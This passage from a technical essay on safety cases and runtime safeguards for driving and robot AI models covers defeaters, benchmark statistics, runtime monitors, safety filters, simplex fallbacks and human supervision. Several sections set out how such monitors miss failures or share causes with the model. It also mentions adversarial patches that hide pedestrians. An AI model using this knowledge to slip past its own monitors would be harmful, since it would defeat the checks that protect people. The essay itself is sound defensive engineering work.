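Yu and colleagues turned the results into two GSN templates. The *Reject Instruction* pattern supports the claim that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the *Accept Adequate Instructions* pattern supports the claim that it follows safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as being at an intersection. Engineers fill in the details of their own system and keep dividing the claims until they can attach evidence to each.

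The evidence for these lowest claims is the weakest part of the method. Under RAISE, engineers look for this evidence in the system's existing documents and outputs. Yu and colleagues describe no new driving tests, and claims such as "SimLingo is able to reject dangerous instructions" include no maximum failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the car follows fewer than one dangerous instruction in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Showing this separately for each of the nine situations would take about 27,000 trials.

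The trials would also have to record what the car does, because a driving model's written output can differ from how it drives. Some claims may need different sensors. For example, if SimLingo's camera faces only forwards, it can't show whether someone is standing behind the car.

Yu and colleagues set the context of their argument as the CARLA driving simulator, where other road users behave randomly. Their top claim that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use" therefore applies only to simulated traffic, and a developer who put the model in a real car would have to support every claim again. The simulator also affected the choice of goals. Yu and colleagues justify accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points on the way to the destination. For a real car, the justification should be the harm that could result from refusing a safe instruction.

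RAISE is still useful as a list of claims that a developer would need to support. Yu and colleagues plan to extend it to ambiguous or adversarial instructions, conflicts between inputs, and uncertainty.

### Assurance 2.0 and reasons to doubt

GSN diagrams mostly set out reasons to believe a claim. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also requires developers to record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or evidence. Developers can answer a defeater with evidence, change the claim or the system, or openly accept the remaining doubt as a risk.

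The framework allows five kinds of step in an argument:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific.
- Substitution replaces one claim with another that is equivalent or more useful.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation supports a claim with arithmetic.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result or an analysis.

A side claim explains why a step is valid. For example, replacing "the model works on the road" with "the model works on these test images" requires a side claim that the images represent the road.

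Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This is a very high standard for a model that will encounter situations nobody has thought of. To make the search for defeaters more systematic, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divides development into requirements, testing and the period after deployment. It then examines each stage under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. A checklist like this helps a team avoid overlooking a whole category, but it can't show that the team has found every defeater.

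### A worked example: 97% on a public benchmark

Suppose a developer wants to use a VLM to detect pedestrians and offers a score of 97% on a public benchmark as evidence. The benchmark has 2,000 street images, 200 of which show a pedestrian in the car's path, and the model must say whether each image shows one. These numbers and the 1% limit below are invented.

The claim "the model detects pedestrians" is too vague to test, so the developer first makes it precise, a step called concretion. The claim becomes "In towns, by day and night, the model misses at most 1% of pedestrians in the car's path while the car still has room to stop." In a real safety case, the limit would have to come from the hazard analysis.

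A score of 97% means 60 errors. The model could have missed anywhere from none of the pedestrians, if all 60 were false alarms, to 30% of them, if all were misses. If the detailed results show two misses out of 200 pedestrians, the observed miss rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The benchmark is therefore too small to support the claim, even if its images are perfectly representative.

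The developer also needs to justify using the benchmark as a substitute for the road. At least six defeaters apply to that step.

| Defeater | Reason for doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The supplier may have trained the model on the benchmark's images and answers | Results on images recorded after training ended and never published |
| Shortcut | The model may guess from the question or the street layout | Results without images, and on pairs of images that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present |
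| Shift | The benchmark may not match the car's cameras, speeds, lighting and weather | Miss rates on recordings from the car itself for each condition in the ODD |
| Confidence | The planner may receive a confident "no" when the model should be unsure | Miss rates at the planner's actual braking threshold, with calibration checked on the car's recordings |
| Attack | A printed pattern or some text may hide a pedestrian from the model | Tests with attacks designed for this model, and evidence that the car can brake without it |
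| Subgroup | Most misses may involve children, wheelchair users or construction workers | Separate miss rates for each group from enough independent encounters |

New recordings from the car could help answer several of these at once, but the developer would need many. Showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. For six groups of pedestrians in four combinations of light and weather, that makes 7,200 encounters. A single miss for one group in one combination raises the number needed there to about 475. The developer could combine groups to save time, but only with evidence that the model treats them alike. SMIRK's results for the construction worker show that this can't be assumed.

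The new evidence may also confirm a defeater. If the model misses 4% of pedestrians at night, good daytime results can't make up for this. The developer could limit the claim to daylight, improve the model, or add a sensor that works in the dark and test the combination.

The attack defeater will probably remain partly unresolved, because a model that resists known attacks may fail against a new one, and mathematical guarantees against printed patches hold only up to a stated patch size. The safety argument for the whole car then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The benchmark score supports little more than the initial decision to test the model.

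### When the training data are hidden

SMIRK's team could follow every AMLAS stage because they created the data and trained the network. A company that builds on a general pre-trained model usually can't do either. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and several of its steps fail when another company has trained the model on undisclosed data.

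The scoping and requirements stages still work, since they depend on the car and its hazards. The data stage fails for the original training data. The integrator, the company that builds the model into its product, can specify what those data should contain but can't check whether they are relevant, complete, accurate or balanced, and it has no log of how the supplier collected them. It can specify, check and log any images it uses to fine-tune the model, but a well-documented set of 50,000 driving images doesn't show what the model learned from billions of web pages.

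The learning stage fails for similar reasons. The supplier chose the architecture, the training settings and the version to release, and the integrator can't document the reasons for those choices. Developers following AMLAS are also expected to collect better data when a test reveals a weakness. An integrator can try to correct the weakness by fine-tuning the model but can't find out whether the original data caused it.

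Verification is still possible, but it requires new images because the integrator can't show that the supplier never trained on existing public ones. The integrator also has to keep the new images off any cloud service whose operator might train on them. Deployment testing works too, but its results no longer apply if the supplier changes the model.

These gaps leave engineers with only test results as evidence that the model is safe, whereas an argument under AMLAS also relies on the quality of the model's data and training. Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. An independent auditor who inspected the training data in confidence could provide some of the missing evidence. Otherwise, the integrator can design the system to depend less on the model, for example by adding a conventional component that can brake on its own.

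### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She prefers analyses that look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Recording defeaters responds directly to this problem, but a developer can still choose defeaters that are easy to answer. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists confirmation bias and handling defeaters in practice among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0. Independent reviewers can help, although SMIRK's independent testers accepted the looser limit on repeated misses.

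Experts also disagree about which defeaters are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two industrial safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for a particle accelerator. The experts had rated how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where in the argument it applied and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

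The lowest value comes from the cruise control ratings of why a defeater mattered, and it is less alarming than it looks. The experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, but both gave most defeaters the top rating, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The ratings still don't show that the experts shared a standard. To make the ratings more consistent, Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the defeaters that both experts had rated alike. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, and nobody has tested whether highly rated defeaters are the ones that reveal real dangers.

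The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. It left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A team that already trusts a model because of its benchmark scores could easily treat its safety case the same way.

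Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended that the armed forces write shorter safety cases, prepared by people who know the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

Leveson also objects that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also changed the regulator and many other safety rules, so a later fall in accidents couldn't be credited to safety cases alone. Supporters can reply that severe accidents are too rare for a controlled trial, and that the detailed rules safety cases often replace have seldom been tested that way either. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to return to those rules, but it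 isn't evidence that safety cases work. Researchers could run a smaller experiment by planting known flaws in safety cases and counting how many of them reviewers find, with and without a list of defeaters.

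## Monitors, fallbacks and human supervision during operation

A company that can't inspect a model's training data can still limit the harm from the model's errors. A runtime monitor checks the model during operation and triggers a safe response, such as braking or calling a person, when something looks wrong. This can make the system safer than the model alone, as long as the alarm comes in time and the response doesn't create a new danger.

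### What a monitor can add

Suppose a model fails in one case in 1,000 and its monitor misses one failure in 100. If the two are independent, one case in 100,000 gets through. But some conditions defeat both at once, as when fog hides a pedestrian from a model and a monitor that use the same camera. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of the model's failures defeat both, and the monitor catches 99% of the rest, the share of cases that gets through is

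$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(0.1+0.9\times0.01\right)=0.000109$$

or about one in 9,200. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures would improve this only to one in 9,900, so the developer would gain more by removing shared causes. Proving that the monitor misses few failures is also slow. By the rule of three, showing that it misses at most 1% takes about 300 independent model failures, all caught, which means running about 300,000 cases.

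False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that gives a false alarm on 1% of frames, at ten frames a second, interrupts the car six times a minute. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove fewer false alarms than it would if errors in neighbouring frames were independent. The wait also adds about four metres of travel at 70 km/h before the car responds.

The same monitor could work well in a hospital. Out of 100,000 scans, the model would misread 100, and the monitor would flag 99 of those along with 999 correct readings. Only 9% of the flagged readings would be wrong, but radiologists would have to reread just 1,098 scans.

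### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can score how unusual the picture is, how unusual the model's internal vectors are, or how much its proposed actions disagree. A common score for an internal vector $h$ is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector for familiar inputs and $\Sigma$ describes how those vectors vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which familiar inputs hardly differ.

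Developers often set the alarm threshold from held-out runs in which the robot succeeded. *SAFE* (2025) and *FailureSpot* (2026) use conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during the task, because normal scores change too. *SAFE* warns that the false-alarm rate can drift from its target on new tasks. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues set a monitor modelled on SAFE to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, but on held-out tasks it gave them in 26.5%.

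A model can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation. A monitor that scored only the novelty of the images had an AUROC of 0.874 on tasks it had trained on and 0.661 on new ones. The paper's own method had 0.909 and 0.900. It uses a linear probe on the model's internal vectors to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind the average successful run.

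The table gives the share of failures each monitor detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. Robometer is a separate four-billion-parameter VLM that judges progress from video.

| Monitor | Detected by halfway | Detected by the end | Average point of detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 60% of the way through |
| SAFE-MLP | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% | 67% |
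| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 72% | 56% |

The best monitor still missed 23% of failures, and none had caught more than 37% by the halfway point. Computing time varied much more than accuracy. The probe took 0.026 milliseconds per reading, while Robometer took 550 milliseconds, long enough for a hand moving at one metre a second to travel 55 centimetres. On a real arm, the results for single tasks are too noisy to rely on, because each comes from 20 attempts. For example, the probe's AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it didn't.

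AUROC can also overstate how well a monitor detects failures. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' experiments, every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures perfectly from successes. When the researchers compared only the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of one monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe may benefit from the same cue, since its score tends to rise when an attempt takes longer than average.

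*VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested two scores for detecting failures, one that detects them early and another that is more accurate. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it wastes more than it saves, if each alarm stops the robot arm, resets the scene and starts the attempt again. One of their monitors raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for some time. It caught 87.9% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping a failed attempt at that point saves 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset, while a false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures. With about one attempt in seven failing, the monitor would break even if it gave false alarms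 in 1.01% of successful attempts, but it gave them in 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at only 2.0% to 3.3%.

These figures count only lost time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the same calculation would allow false alarms in about 11% of successful attempts. The monitor would then be worth using. Its value therefore depends on both the consequences of a failure and how well the monitor detects failures.

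An alarm also needs a response that works. The researchers restored saved moments from 66 failed attempts and either let the robot continue or made it release the object, back away and try again. In 32 of the 66 attempts, neither option reached an estimated 50% chance of success at any saved moment. A better recovery method might have succeeded in some of these attempts.

### Comparing sensors

In a system with several sensors, a monitor can check whether they agree. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each misses 1% of pedestrians and reports one false obstacle every ten hours. If the car brakes when either sensor reports something, it misses only 0.01% of pedestrians but brakes unnecessarily every five hours. If it brakes only when both agree, it almost never brakes unnecessarily but misses about 2% of pedestrians. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, requires radar and camera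 to agree, which reduces unnecessary braking but increases misses.

A multimodal Transformer merges its inputs before it produces an answer, so its output doesn't show whether the camera and lidar data conflicted. Checking for such conflicts requires a separate detector for each sensor.

A monitor that uses information from the model can share the model's failures. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a robot safety filter that identifies the target object from a few of the model's attention heads and treats everything else as an obstacle. This is fast enough to repeat at every step, whereas asking a VLM to find the obstacles is too slow for the control loop. But if the model reaches for the wrong object, the filter will probably treat that object as the target too.

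### Limits on what the model can do

Mondal and Jagtap found no rule-based filters or guaranteed limits on actions in any of the robot and driving models they reviewed. In one of their examples, GR00T N1 mistakes a hand for an industrial object. A cap on the arm's force and speed would reduce the injury even if the model didn't recognise the hand, but it wouldn't keep the arm away from the hand, and it would slow down all the robot's other work.

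A control barrier function allows faster movement where there is room for it. The engineer defines a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle, and requires

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha=2$ per second, the arm may approach an obstacle at 20 centimetres a second from 10 centimetres away, but at only 2 centimetres a second from 1 centimetre away. If the model's command breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

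*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied such a filter to $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. The filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and took 0.356 milliseconds per step. It protects only the robot's hand, and only from the one obstacle that a VLM rates most dangerous. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) built a filter that covers the whole arm and any object it holds, and tested both filters under the same rules.

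| | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed about the same share of tasks safely, because it more often kept the robot from finishing. A filter can also make the model behave erratically, as Hu and colleagues found when theirs pushed the arm into positions that were rare in training.

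Both filters come with a mathematical proof, yet VLPSA still had collisions in about one in eleven attempts. The proofs assume that obstacle positions are known. Hu and colleagues blame most of the remaining collisions on obstacles that the perception software misidentified, misplaced or represented as too small. Wilkinson and colleagues cite obstacles that no camera captured, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a flaw in the simulator. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also reports that collision rates stayed high on two tasks when the filter had to locate obstacles from images.

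Wilkinson and colleagues' filter checked commands to a real arm 150 times a second, using a safety map recalculated 40 times a second from two lidars and two stereo cameras. A person's hand moving at two metres a second travels five centimetres between map updates. Because the robot has to touch its target, an object detector finds the target and the software deletes it from the map. If the detector mistook a hand for the target, the filter would stop protecting the hand. Adding this filter to GR00T N1 would therefore reduce but not eliminate the danger of confusing a hand with an object.

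### The simplex architecture

A filter adjusts commands, whereas the simplex architecture transfers control to a second, simpler controller that has been verified. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. A checker prevents the fast program from changing the items and confirms that its result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

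A simplex system checks whether its simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe after a steering command, because it is often impossible to check whether the command itself is correct. On the dry road in the earlier braking example, a car at 70 km/h needs 33 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels two metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over when a stationary obstacle is about 35 metres away. Until then, the complex controller can do anything that preserves this margin.

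Sha uses the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with over 25 years of use behind them. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the backup can handle.

The safety case then depends much less on the complex controller. Engineers have to show that its faults can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs in time and works despite the faults they have assumed. An unverified Transformer can be the complex controller, but deciding when to switch requires good enough knowledge of the state of the world.

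Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, address that problem for cars. A simple lidar algorithm looks for obstacles, and if the learned perception has missed one, the safety layer overrides it. Geometry guarantees that the algorithm detects any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y\ge kx+b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k=0.01$ and $b=0.1$ metres, the guarantee at 50 metres covers obstacles at least 60 centimetres high. It would cover a standing child but not a person lying on the road. The car has to drive slowly enough to stop for anything that the algorithm detects only at close range.

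An earlier version could only stop the car when a plan failed the check. The new design first requests another plan from the learned system, and stops the car only if that plan also fails. Safety standards normally forbid the safety layer from using the learned system's lane markings, but the new design allows it under stated conditions, for example when lane detection doesn't depend on obstacle detection. The definition of independence still allows both to use the same sensor data, so glare could affect both. A single Transformer such as DriveTransformer wouldn't meet the independence condition, because it exchanges information between lanes and road users at every layer.

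Simplex reduces performance because the complex controller may operate only within the region from which the simple one can safely recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to enlarge this region by switching between several verified controllers as conditions change.

### When there is no safe fallback

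According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the simple controller typically brings the system to a halt. Stopping is safe for a robot arm on a table unless someone is trapped under the arm. A humanoid robot controlled by GR00T N1 may fall on someone if its motors stop. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and an aircraft has to keep flying. A model can safely decline to read a brain scan at night only if a radiologist is available to read it before treatment has to start.

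A system can also choose the wrong fallback because it has misjudged the situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her and stopped. Because its software misjudged the type of collision, the robotaxi then pulled over, which is normally the safe response, and dragged her about six metres.

Some uses have no simple, verifiable controller that keeps people safe. A monitor can then report danger but not remove it, so the developer must either narrow the ODD until a fallback exists or not use the model.

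### People as a fallback

People who supervise a model also make mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them err more often than their ordinary skill would suggest. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

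If a model errs once in 1,000 cases and an experienced reader corrects 46% of the errors, about one error per 1,800 cases remains uncorrected. An independent monitor that missed 1% of errors would let through only one per 100,000 cases. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, though, and readers can do better with AI than without it. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

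Drivers also trust automation too much. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track for half an hour, then face an obstacle that the system didn't avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. So checking that a driver's eyes are on the road doesn't establish that the driver will act.

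Distracted drivers also need time to resume control. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to do so when there was no emergency. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels roughly 40 to 500 metres. At that speed, a car reaches a pedestrian 57 metres ahead in about three seconds. Drivers may react faster in an emergency, but a safety case can't rely on a driver who is reading to prevent this collision.

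Remote supervision is also vulnerable to common-cause failures, because a team large enough for ordinary days can be too small when one event affects every car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Waymo reported that the sudden rise in requests caused a backlog and that the resulting delays added to congestion.

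Employers can measure how well supervisors catch errors by planting known errors among real cases, as airports do by inserting pictures of weapons into luggage scans. A hospital can also have radiologists record their own reading before they see the model's, although the model then saves less time.

### Monitoring and updates after release

A model's error rate can change after release because a hospital buys a new scanner or its patient population changes. Suppose radiologists check a random sample of 1,000 scans each month and the normal error rate is 1%, so they should find about ten errors. If they investigate whenever they find 17 or more, they will get a false warning about once every three years. If the error rate doubles, they will have a 78% chance of noticing within a month. The sample has to include scans the monitor didn't flag, because checking only flagged scans would not reveal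 the errors it misses.

Studying rare failures requires data from many sites, and one purpose of incident reporting is to collect it. In June 2025, NHTSA set a five-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes involving automated driving. Such reports are useful only if they are complete. Cruise left its vehicle's dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

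Updating a model can invalidate its monitor as well as its test results. A progress probe reads the internal vectors of one trained model, and retraining can change what those vectors mean even if the model improves. The developer then has to refit the probe, reset the threshold, and measure again how many of the model's failures the monitor misses. They can collect this evidence by running the new version on live sensor data without giving it control, and comparing its decisions with the old version's. This comparison can't show how other road users would respond to the new version's driving.

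Regulators therefore need to know which changes require a new review. The FDA can authorise specified updates in advance under a plan, which works if the plan covers the monitor and the fallback as well as the model. A fix for a known fault needs the same scrutiny as any other change. After Waymo updated its software to stop its cars illegally passing school buses, school officials in Austin reported further violations.
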